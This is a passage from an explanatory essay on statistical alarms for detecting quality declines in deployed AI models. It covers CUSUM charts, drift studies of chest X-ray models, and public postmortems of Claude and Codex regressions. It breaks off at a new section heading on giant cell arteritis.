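Suppose a fault makes one signal worse by 3 standard deviations and leaves the other 19 alone. The combined score rises by only 3/√20, or 0.67. Anyone watching that signal alone would probably notice the change, but the noise of the other 19 hides it in the combined score.

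An alternative to summing the 20 signals is to watch only the largest. The limit then has to be higher than for a single signal, because any of the 20 could cause a false alarm. If each had a 1% risk per week, at least one would give a false alarm in 18% of weeks. The table shows how often each rule would detect the fault in a single week, with both limits set so that a healthy model triggers each rule in 1% of weeks.

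| Fault | Combined score | Largest single signal |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 signals worse by 0.5 | 46% | 5% |
| One signal worse by 3 | 5% | 39% |

*Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) describes the same pattern for alarms that accumulate evidence over time. It is less clear how many signals a fault must affect before the sum becomes the better choice. In the simulations of *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), the sum was faster once three sensors were affected. *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (2024) used 20 streams and kept the total size of the change constant. Tests that pool information across streams did better only when the change affected about eight of them, but they were compared with a more elaborate test than simply taking the maximum.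 *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) places the theoretical threshold near the square root of the number of streams. That would be four or five out of 20, but the theory is about very large numbers of streams.

An operator who wants to catch unforeseen faults cannot know how many signals they will affect. *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data* (2017) concludes that neither rule is reliable in that situation. One compromise is to add up only the signals that exceed a threshold, which excludes most of the noise from healthy signals. Another is to run both rules and set each to raise a false alarm in 0.5% of weeks. In the example above, the pair would detect the widespread fault at least 37% of the time and the isolated one at least 32% of the time. This is slightly less often than the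 better rule for each fault would manage alone, but the pair can detect both.

All these figures assume that the signals vary independently in healthy weeks. Retries, complaints and abandoned sessions do not, since a slow website makes all three worse. If every pair of signals has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their sum is

$$\sqrt{K\,[1+(K-1)\rho]}$$

With 20 signals and a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the sum is 11.6, instead of 4.5 for independent signals. The widespread fault then raises the combined score by 0.86 instead of 2.24, and the chance of detecting it in a single week falls from 46% to 7%. The 20 signals carry about as much information as three independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise the score by only 0.91. GPs who order CRP as well as an ESR gain little for much the same reason.

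Correlation can make an isolated fault easier to find, though, if the operator subtracts the average of the other 19 signals from each one. This removes part of the noise the signals share, so the shift of 3 becomes 3.5 standard deviations.

### Accumulating evidence from week to week

A limit on each week's score ignores the weeks before it. Five slightly bad weeks in a row are stronger evidence than one, and the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which the statistician Ewan Page introduced in 1954, takes this into account. It keeps a running total:

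$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

The alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. While the model is healthy, $Z_t$ averages zero, so subtracting $k$ pulls $C_t$ back toward zero. $C_t$ climbs after a fault raises $Z_t$ by more than $k$.

The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with simulated readings. The first seven have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth on, the mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. The allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 5.

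| Reading | Value | Standardised | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (mean rises) | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 (alarm) | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

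The alarm comes at the fifth reading after the change, and the chart's total was just short of the limit at the fourth. The highest reading in the run, 60.7, came before the change, so any limit on single readings low enough to catch the change would have given a false alarm first. The chart is less accurate at dating the change. Its total was last at zero after the first reading of the run, which would suggest that the change began six readings earlier than it did.

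A CUSUM also helps with slow declines. If quality falls by 0.1 standard deviations a week against a frozen baseline, the weekly gap takes 30 weeks to reach 3 standard deviations, but without noise the CUSUM's running total passes 5 in week 15.

### False alarms and delay

Statisticians judge such charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long while nothing is wrong and short after a fault. The textbook chapter compares a limit of 3 standard deviations on single readings with the CUSUM above and with a moving average that gives recent readings more weight. Each chart watches for changes in both directions. If the readings are weekly, the figures are weeks:

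| Shift, in standard deviations | Single readings | CUSUM | Weighted moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of 1 four times as fast as the single-reading limit but a shift of 3 slightly more slowly, so quality engineers often run both. An AI operator needs an alarm only when the index gets worse, so a one-sided chart is enough. With the same settings, it gives a false alarm every 931 weeks on average, or about every 18 years, according to tables published by the software company SAS. A company monitoring 40 models would get one about every five months.

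Those figures hold only if the baseline is accurate. An operator who estimates it from 16 healthy weeks will typically be off by a quarter of a standard deviation. If that error makes the model look worse than it is, the average time between false alarms falls from 931 weeks to 142. An equal error in the other direction lengthens the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10 weeks to 17.

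Raising the limit makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only modestly. In the SAS tables, raising $h$ from 3 to 6 lengthens the time between false alarms from 118 weeks to 2,553, while the delay in detecting a shift of 1 grows only from 6.4 weeks to 12.4. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general rule that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows only linearly.

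To make the chart more sensitive after a model update, an operator can start the running total at half the limit instead of at zero. If the fault is present from the start, this cuts the two-sided chart's delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 10.4 weeks to 6.4. The time between false alarms falls only from 465 weeks to 430.

### Which part of the delay is worth having?

No alarm can be both arbitrarily fast and free of false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the mathematics of this trade-off. After a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, each normally distributed reading adds on average $\delta^2/2$ to the evidence for a change, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. To keep false alarms down to one in every $\gamma$ readings, the limit on that evidence has to be about $\ln\gamma$. Dividing one by the other gives

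$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{2\ln\gamma}{\delta^2}$$

At a given false-alarm rate, halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long. If false alarms are very rare and the distributions before and after the change are known, the CUSUM achieves this delay, and no other method can do better.

At realistic settings the penalty is a little milder, with the delay roughly tripling when the shift is halved. For a chart tuned to each size of shift, with false alarms 700 to 930 weeks apart, the SAS tables give average delays of 28.8 weeks for a shift of 0.5, 10.4 weeks for a shift of 1 and 3.3 weeks for a shift of 2.

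Dilution therefore slows detection. The next table shows how long a one-sided CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 would need to detect each fault from the 20-signal example. The times are interpolated between the published values.

| Fault | Rise in combined score | Average delay in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 worse by 0.5, independent signals | 2.24 | 3 to 4 |
| All 20 worse by 0.5, correlation of 0.3 | 0.86 | About 13 |
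| One worse by 3, independent signals | 0.67 | About 21 |
| One worse by 3, correlation of 0.3 | 0.26 | More than 130 |

Twenty separate charts, one for each signal, would detect the isolated fault in about four weeks. Each limit would have to be about 8 instead of 5 to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

The formula separates two causes of delay. The first is the need to keep false alarms rare, which adds little delay because it enters only through a logarithm. Reducing false alarms from one every 118 weeks to one every 931 adds four weeks to the detection of a shift of 1.

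The other cause is a weak signal, a defect the operator should try to fix. Suppose a fault lowers the success rate by 1.5 points, and scoring 1,000 conversations a week gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The shift is then 1 standard error, and the delay is about 10 weeks. Scoring 4,000 conversations a week halves the standard error, which doubles the shift and cuts the delay to four weeks with no extra false alarms. Scoring more conversations reduces only sampling noise, not real week-to-week changes in what users do.

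A late signal is also a defect. The ESR is slower than CRP but had almost the same specificity in the UK cohort, so the extra delay did not reduce false alarms. An AI index would have the same fault if it included complaints that staff took a month to classify. Feeding a 30-day average into a CUSUM also adds delay, with little benefit, because the running total already smooths the noise.

Taking readings more often is a partial remedy. Xie and colleagues give an example in which a CUSUM detects a shift of 0.1 standard deviations after 60 readings, which would take two months with daily readings but one second at 60 a second. However, splitting a week's conversations into seven daily readings adds no evidence. Each daily reading is noisier, so a small fault takes about as long to detect as before, although a severe one could set off the alarm within days.

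The quality of the signal also mattered when Schirmer and colleagues monitored models for harmful answers. Their alarms caught nearly all of these answers with a checker trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose safety model on a different dataset.

### Composite alarms for chest X-ray models

Hospitals seldom have up-to-date diagnoses for checking an AI model that reads X-rays. In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) therefore compared recent X-rays with a reference set using metadata (such as the patient's age and the angle of the image), a compressed description of the image's appearance, and the model's predictions. They standardised and weighted the differences, then combined them into one value. This value followed the model's accuracy well in a Spanish archive, though the researchers had simulated the drift.

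*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural test, studying 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The model's average area under the curve (AUROC) stayed level through the first wave, but a test that compared images and predictions with earlier ones detected the change in the data after a delay.

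Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance figures are a poor guide to drift, but an operator mainly wants to know whether the model has become worse, and a drift that leaves accuracy unchanged may be harmless. Their results for averaging are more worrying. When they simulated a change in which hospital site the patients came from, scores averaged over all diseases moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual diseases were more sensitive. An average over 14 diseases can dilute a change in one of them, just as a sum of 20 signals can dilute a change in one signal. With 4,000 images, which a small clinic might need months to collect, the drift test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it never came close to significance.

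*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) tested CheXstray's successor, MMC+, on all 90,581 chest X-ray studies that Massachusetts General Hospital performed between July 2019 and June 2021. The last three months of 2019 served as the reference. Every day, the system measured how far the metadata, image appearance and model predictions from the previous 30 days differed from that reference. It standardised these distances and gave the three groups equal weight. Within the metadata, features received more weight if their changes had correlated with changes in accuracy during the reference period.

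The researchers could not set the limit from examples of drift, because the reference period contained none. They used Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. For a false-alarm probability of $p$ per window, it gives a limit of

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

With $p$ at 1%, the limit is about 10 standard deviations. If the researchers had assumed a normal distribution, 2.3 would have been enough, but their weaker assumption requires a higher limit.

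In this case they lost little by it. MMC+ was steady for two months, climbed steeply from mid-March 2020 and never came back down. It crossed the limit about 27 days after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March, with no false alarms before that date. Nearly doubling the limit, to 19.3, would have delayed the alarm by only three more days. The 30-day window therefore probably caused most of the 27-day delay, because at first it contained mainly X-rays from before the emergency. A 15-day window would have reacted sooner but with more noise.

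The alarm was less informative about accuracy. The AUROC for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) was within 3 standard deviations of its reference average in 71% of windows when MMC+ was below 10, but in only 5% when MMC+ was above 10. For lung opacity, the share fell from 83% to 10%, but in that case the model had improved. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the share barely changed. Merkow and colleagues call a high value "a sensitive but not specific indicator of performance shifts", which would also fairly describe what doctors hope for from the ESR.

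Even the evidence that MMC+ is sensitive is thin. Neighbouring 30-day windows share 29 days of data, and all the alarms come from one very large event, so the 713 windows amount to a single test. Comparing accuracy above and below the limit essentially compares the periods before and after March 2020, so it can't show how MMC+ would respond to a small fault.

The separate components helped explain the change by revealing a shift in how the X-rays were taken, which the total alone would not have shown. From about June 2020, the share taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. Hearts look larger in such images, and the model became worse at recognising enlarged hearts.

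### A composite that reached its maximum

Some composites count alarms instead of adding measurements. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested one on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. A simple model learned to predict defaults from loans made in 2008, and four monitors then compared each later year with 2008. Each monitor was either on or off. The composite added the weights of those that were on:

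| Monitor | Weight | Limit | Reading in 2009 | Reading in 2011 | Reading in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in borrowers' data | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.506 | 1.402 | 1.647 |
| Uncertainty of predictions | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Change in confidence | 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.069 | 0.152 | 0.261 |
| Change in risk scores | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.243 | 0.489 |
| **Composite** | | | **0.583** | **0.833** | **1.000** |

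Solozobov had introduced no fault in this run, but borrowers and lending standards changed over the years, and the composite stayed at its maximum from 2012 to 2018. When he added random noise to the borrowers' data to imitate a fault, the composite could not rise any further in those years, and it differed from the fault-free run only in 2011, by 0.167. The underlying measurements still rose, in one case by as much as 1.84.

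Solozobov regards the steps from 0.583 to 1.000 as a useful scale of severity. But the rating jumped from "low" to "critical" in 2011 because one monitor read 0.152, just over its limit of 0.15. Two monitors had already triggered in the first year, so the composite was never zero. Solozobov says that keeping a model unchanged for ten years is a deliberately harsh test. Regular retraining would have delayed the saturation, but an operator can avoid the problem more simply by adding the monitors' standardised values and applying a limit only to the total.

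In another run, Solozobov changed up to 25% of the recorded outcomes but not the borrowers' data. None of the four monitors' readings changed. They use only the data and the predictions, so they cannot detect a change in which borrowers repay.

### Ten drift detectors compared

Some drift detectors use the true outcomes to track a model's error rate and give an alarm when it rises. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran ten of them, including a CUSUM, on 16 data streams with known changes. The detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

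No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN, which compares older and newer readings in a window of adjustable length, found the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM, which flags a rise in the error rate above its earlier level, gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

Even this ranking depends on the model being monitored. The researchers ran three detectors on the same gradually changing stream with different prediction models, and two of those models appear here. The delay is an average over the changes the detector found.

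| Prediction model | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Delay in cases | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Decision tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Decision tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Decision tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

DDM gave the fewest false alarms of the three with naive Bayes, a simple probability model, but the most with a decision tree, about 170 times as many. The CUSUM missed about half of the changes. No one would expect this from its textbook run lengths, because those apply to a sudden, permanent shift in independent readings. All the detectors ran at their default settings, and tuning would probably have improved some of them. An operator would have to tune them on the model in question, using deliberately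 introduced faults, and retune them when the model changed.

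## Have broad signals caught real faults in deployed AI models?

Researchers who test drift detectors know when each change in the data began, but a company that runs an AI model may learn of a fault only weeks after it starts. Since August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of three periods in which many users said a model had gotten worse. Complaints prompted all three investigations, and the companies' own tests were little help at first.

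### August and September 2025: Anthropic's serving bugs

In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Sam McAllister explains that the first complaints about Claude came in early August, but the company began to investigate only late in the month, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

The oldest of the three bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers. It started on 5 August with 0.8% of requests, according to McAllister, and spread after 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, InfoQ reports. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one of the other bugs put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the other made the system choose weaker responses too often.

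A bug that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes an average. If it cut the success rate on those requests from 75% to 55%, the overall rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points. Anthropic would have had to score about 73,000 conversations a week for that fall to equal one standard error, and even then a CUSUM would have taken about ten weeks to detect it. If the bug had affected 16% of requests for weeks, the overall rate would have fallen by 3.2 points, and a CUSUM based on 4,000 conversations a week would have detected the fall in about two weeks.

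Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problem. In the passage that Willison quotes, the company explains that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets full marks on a test that scores only the finished task, but a user watching it work sees the mistake. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback.

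The routing bug lasted 30 days, until 4 September. In its incident log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it "identify and isolate" the bugs, so the complaints helped to find the causes as well as raise the alarm. The earliest complaints may not have been about the bug, though. With millions of users, 0.8% of requests is a lot of bad answers, but some people would have complained in early August even without the bug.

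### October 2025: OpenAI's Codex investigation

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of a new model for it on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, reports that neither staff use nor top-line product metrics gave immediate evidence of a problem. OpenAI still assigned a group of engineers to spend a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one at a time.

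One of their tools was a set of models that predicted hourly user retention. Tibo doesn't define the term, but it presumably means the share of users still working an hour later. The inputs included the version of Codex, the operating system, the time of day, the server cluster, the type of hardware and the user's payment plan. Such a model can show whether users on one type of hardware leave sooner than users on other types under otherwise similar conditions.

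Breaking retention down by hardware can reveal a fault that the total hides. In an invented example, 80% of users stay for another hour, but only 76% of those on an old type of chip do. If that chip serves 5% of requests, it lowers overall retention by 0.2 points, which nobody would notice, but the breakdown shows the 4-point gap. A statistical model with many inputs will also show some gaps by chance, so each one needs a direct test. OpenAI ran its evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight problems on some older machines. The retention analysis gave this finding "some support", and OpenAI removed the machines.

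The engineers found several other problems:

| Problem | Evidence | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Codex became less accurate when it had to summarise a long session repeatedly | User feedback, confirmed by evaluations | Improved the summaries and warned users |
| A sampling bug made some answers switch language in mid-sentence | User reports; under 0.25% of sessions | Prepared a fix |
| After a failed edit, Codex sometimes deleted the file and created it again | User reports | Planned measures to limit risky edits |
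| Codex retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | A few sessions that users had reported | Began work on long-running tasks |

Tibo concludes that no single large fault explained the complaints, and attributes them to a combination of smaller faults and changes in behaviour over time. That may be right, but good engineers searching for a week would probably find small faults in any large service, whether or not users were complaining. GPs who order many scans for a tired patient have the same difficulty deciding whether an abnormality explains the tiredness.

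Codex summarises a session when the conversation nearly fills the model's working memory, and a growing share of sessions reached that point. This summarising problem gave users worse answers, and OpenAI could do something about it. But an index with a baseline adjusted for session length would have classed the decline as a change in usage.

### A regression the investigation missed

*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes a fault that was already in Codex when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. In a version released on 1 October, a security routine that ran before the main program started deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. On some scientific computing setups, the programs that Codex launched then used much slower substitutes. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24, and he says some work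 on graphics chips ran 100 to 300 times slower.

The main claim holds up. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day and thanked him for the investigation in the release notes. By then the fault had lasted 100 days, and nothing in Tibo's list of findings resembles it.

The fault can't have started the wave of complaints, because the complaints began two weeks before the faulty version came out. Nobody knows how many users it affected. Tibo's team had tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first with the fault. They found no regression, probably because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. The team had also heard from users whose tasks took much longer than expected, and blamed the growing time limits. Some of those users may have had this fault instead, but nobody has confirmed it.

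### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code began to build in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes, all of them outside the weights:

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, so the model thought less before answering | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower scores, known before release |
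| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing; the code passed human and automated review |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Nothing at first, then a 3% drop in a wider set of tests |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

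Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed when it lowered the reasoning effort, because delays had been so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change inside the product. The complaints therefore showed that users minded the loss of quality more than the company had expected, rather than revealing a hidden fault.

The bug was a better test of the alarm. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from most of the staff, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. InfoQ (2026) reports that when the company later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

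The bug also stopped the servers from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A composite alarm that included the cost of a session might therefore have caught the bug, even if it wasn't designed to detect lost reasoning, but only if enough sessions were affected to change the average.

The third change shows that finding a fault can depend on which specific tests are run. The instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

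By then the complaints were a poor guide to when faults began or ended. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described weeks of complaints on X, GitHub and Reddit. Anthropic had already fixed the first two problems by then, and it introduced the third that same day. Online complaints continue after their cause is fixed, much as the ESR stays high after an infection has cleared. A new fault that begins during such a wave is also harder to notice, because complaints are already high.

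One user's measurements were more informative than most of the posts. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code sessions, with more than 234,000 tool uses, and found that the tool was performing worse than it had for her earlier. Her method was similar to comparing a patient's ESR with that patient's own earlier results. Unlike a count of complaints, it compared similar work with similar work.

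### Complaints without a confirmed fault

Users also complain of decline after many launches, and some of these complaints are right, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Most of these complaints never get a public explanation. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) reported a fault that Anthropic had confirmed and called it notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

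The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are a typical unresolved case. Within days of the model's release, praise gave way to accusations that OpenAI had made it less intelligent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026). Users writing in Chinese seemed to complain most, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The article suggests that OpenAI was short of computing power, but quotes no confirmation from the company. It reports that some users noticed an improvement after an app update on 15 September, but this is weak evidence because people often report improvements after any update.

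OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a different problem with the launch. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that many paying users had to wait for access because the model went first to business customers on the company's cybersecurity platform. The delay explains some of the anger but is not evidence about the quality of the answers.

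Users also shared a more specific test, which asked the model for random choices, such as numbers, and compared the results with those of known GPT models. Models choose some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models, so it can suggest which one answered. A careful study could use this to check the claim about weaker models, but the article gives no count of users whose results pointed to a weaker model.

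Users' impressions of a model can be unreliable. In a discussion reproduced by Frontpage, a developer who runs a consumer product built on language models says heavy users always think the model is declining, even when every available statistic shows otherwise. The developer also says that several times, after they announced an improvement that had not gone live, users immediately wrote in to say the missing performance was back.

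The same commenter suggests how users can be right that results got worse but wrong about the cause. A programmer may repeat the "same" request on a project that has grown for a month, which makes the task harder. Newcomers may give the model hints that they later stop giving. Conversations also tend to get longer, which reduces accuracy.

### Public trackers

Several outsiders have tried to measure performance by running the same tests repeatedly instead of relying on impressions. MarginLab built a tracker to do this after reading Anthropic's account of the 2025 bugs. The tracker runs Claude Code every day on selected tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming work, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so it tests the harness as well as the model.

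At the end of January 2026, the tracker showed a drop of about 4% over a month, which its operator called statistically significant. It ran about 50 tasks a day, once each. If the model passes 50% to 60% of them, the 95% margin of error for one day is about ±14 points. Over a month, it shrinks to about ±2.5 points if the runs are independent and the baseline is exact. But the baseline also came from a limited number of runs, so a 4-point drop was suggestive at best.

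During the discussion, an engineer on the Claude Code team disclosed that a fault had entered the harness on 26 January and that the company had removed it on the 28th. A two-day fault would have had to cut the pass rate by 60 points on those days to lower a 30-day average by 4, so the drop must have come mostly from chance or something else.

A co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would give as many results in a day as MarginLab collected in a month. They would also cost 30 times as much as the tracker's 50 daily tasks, which its operator priced at $100 to $150 without a subscription.

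Broken tasks are another weakness. In an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated review by OpenAI flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 249. If no correct answer can pass a task, the model fails it every time, so the task doesn't bias a comparison of the model with its own past. But it adds cost and can't reveal a decline. MarginLab's selection may have avoided some of these tasks.

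Other trackers are simpler. LLM Weather sends seven fixed prompts to each model every four hours and reports that something has changed, not why, according to its *About & Methodology* page. This signal is explicitly non-specific, but seven prompts cover very little of what people do with a model. Another site, diditgetdumber.com, runs no tests and collects users' reports about Claude Code and Codex, according to AI Productivity. This makes complaints easier to count but not more accurate.

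### AI Stupid Level and its retracted alarms

The most fully documented tracker is AI Stupid Level, which has tested models since 8 August 2025. According to its *Methodology*, every four hours each model attempts seven coding tasks, seven times each. Each model also takes longer reasoning and tool-use tests once a day, and attempts two short coding problems every hour to catch a sudden collapse in performance.

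For slower declines the site uses the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (\bar{x}_t - x_t - \delta)$$

where $x_t$ is the day's score, $\bar{x}_t$ is the average since the last reset and $\delta$ is a tolerance of 0.01. The alarm goes off when $m_t$ has risen more than 0.30 above its lowest point. A steady drop of 5 points adds about 0.04 a day, so the alarm should come in about eight days. In the site's own simulations, this is how often the test detected a lasting drop within 30 days, with the median delay in brackets:

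| Day-to-day noise, in points | Drop of 3 | Drop of 5 | Drop of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% (18 days) | 100% (8 days) | 100% (3 days) | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 | 88% (15 days) | 100% (7 days) | 100% (3 days) | One in about 4,400 days |
| 5 | 84% (11 days) | 98% (5 days) | 99% (2 days) | One in about 180 days |

By its own account, the site will miss drops of about 2 points or less, because the average $\bar{x}_t$ slowly falls toward the new level, as any rolling baseline does. If a 2-point drop follows 60 healthy days, $m_t$ rises by only about 0.23 before it starts to fall again, and it never reaches 0.30 unless noise pushes it higher.

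Those simulations describe the current method, which is better than the old one. Until 13 September 2026, the hourly test raised an alarm whenever the daily average fell by 10%, without checking whether chance could explain the drop. It also cut off answers at 500 tokens, which could make a long correct answer look like a failure. AI Stupid Level has since retracted all 446 resulting incidents. It retracted 46 more, each covering a whole provider, because it had combined coding, reasoning and tool-use scores that were on different scales, so a change in which tests contributed could look like a change in the model. It now keeps the three series separate.

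By 8 November 2026, none of the 75 new detectors, three for each of 25 models, had gone off, according to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*. In a replay of old data, the hourly test caught all 22 artificial drops in score from 100 to 50, with a median delay of four hours, but users would notice a drop that large without a tracker.

The site does list changes that providers made without renaming the model. On 12 August 2026, answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro doubled in length overnight and took 72% longer, which is clearly a change but not necessarily a fault. In March, the pass rate of GLM-4.6 fell from 94% to 87%. This is the best candidate for a real decline that a tracker measured, though its cause is unexplained. On its AI Stupid Level home page, the company also advertises a paid service that sends each request to whichever model currently scores best, so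 it gains if customers believe that models change often. It deserves some credit for publishing its retractions despite this incentive.

### Did any tracker get there first?

In their accounts, none of the companies credits a tracker with finding a fault. Anthropic thanks users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

This is unsurprising for the faults of spring 2026. AI Stupid Level tests models through the companies' programming interfaces, which those faults did not affect. MarginLab runs Claude Code, but a benchmark task with no hour-long pause would not trigger the bug that deleted old reasoning. The instruction to be brief lasted four days, or about 200 of MarginLab's runs, and a 3-point drop over 200 runs is smaller than one standard error. Only the lower reasoning effort lasted long enough to be detected. If it lowered scores by 3 points, a tracker using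 the default settings would have needed about three weeks of runs for the drop to reach two standard errors.

The August 2025 bugs affected the API. But AI Stupid Level ran its first test three days after the routing bug began, so it had no results from before the bug to compare with.

### How good an alarm are complaints?

Complaints are as slow and non-specific as the ESR, but they lack an established normal range. A laboratory can compare a patient's ESR with the readings of thousands of healthy people, but nobody has published the normal rate of complaints for an AI model. Unlike different patients' ESR readings, complaints can also influence one another, since one widely shared post can prompt hundreds more.

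The automated measures did worse, but they were not the composite alarm defined at the start. Anthropic's evaluations used prepared tasks, and OpenAI's top-line metrics were not adjusted for usage or accumulated over time, as far as outsiders know. The retention models came closest to such an alarm, but they helped only after engineers broke the data down by hardware. No company has reported running a composite alarm on live traffic during a known fault, so the record neither supports nor refutes the approach.

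The record also doesn't show what share of complaint waves reflect real faults (their positive predictive value), because companies write detailed reports when they find a fault and seldom when they find nothing. Suppose there were 12 waves of complaints in a year and companies confirmed faults behind three. The share would be 25% if the other nine were groundless, but 50% if investigators had missed real faults in three of those. The Codex library fault shows that a serious investigation can miss a real fault. Outsiders also depend on the companies for nearly all the evidence. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic insisted that it had fully documented the causes of the Claude Code problems, but nobody else can inspect the traffic.

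A company could estimate how useful complaints are as an alarm by recording each wave when it starts, before anyone knows the cause, and noting three months later whether a real fault was behind it. It should also investigate a few quiet weeks just as thoroughly. If engineers found as many small faults in those weeks as they did in October 2025, the complaints about Codex gave OpenAI very little information.

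## When does the number look normal although something is wrong?

More than half of the ill patients in the UK cohort had a normal ESR. That figure covers many diseases, and the reasons for the misses are easier to see by looking at just one. A normal ESR is a problem in giant cell (temporal) arteritis because doctors rely on the test to diagnose it.

### Giant cell arteritis with a normal reading

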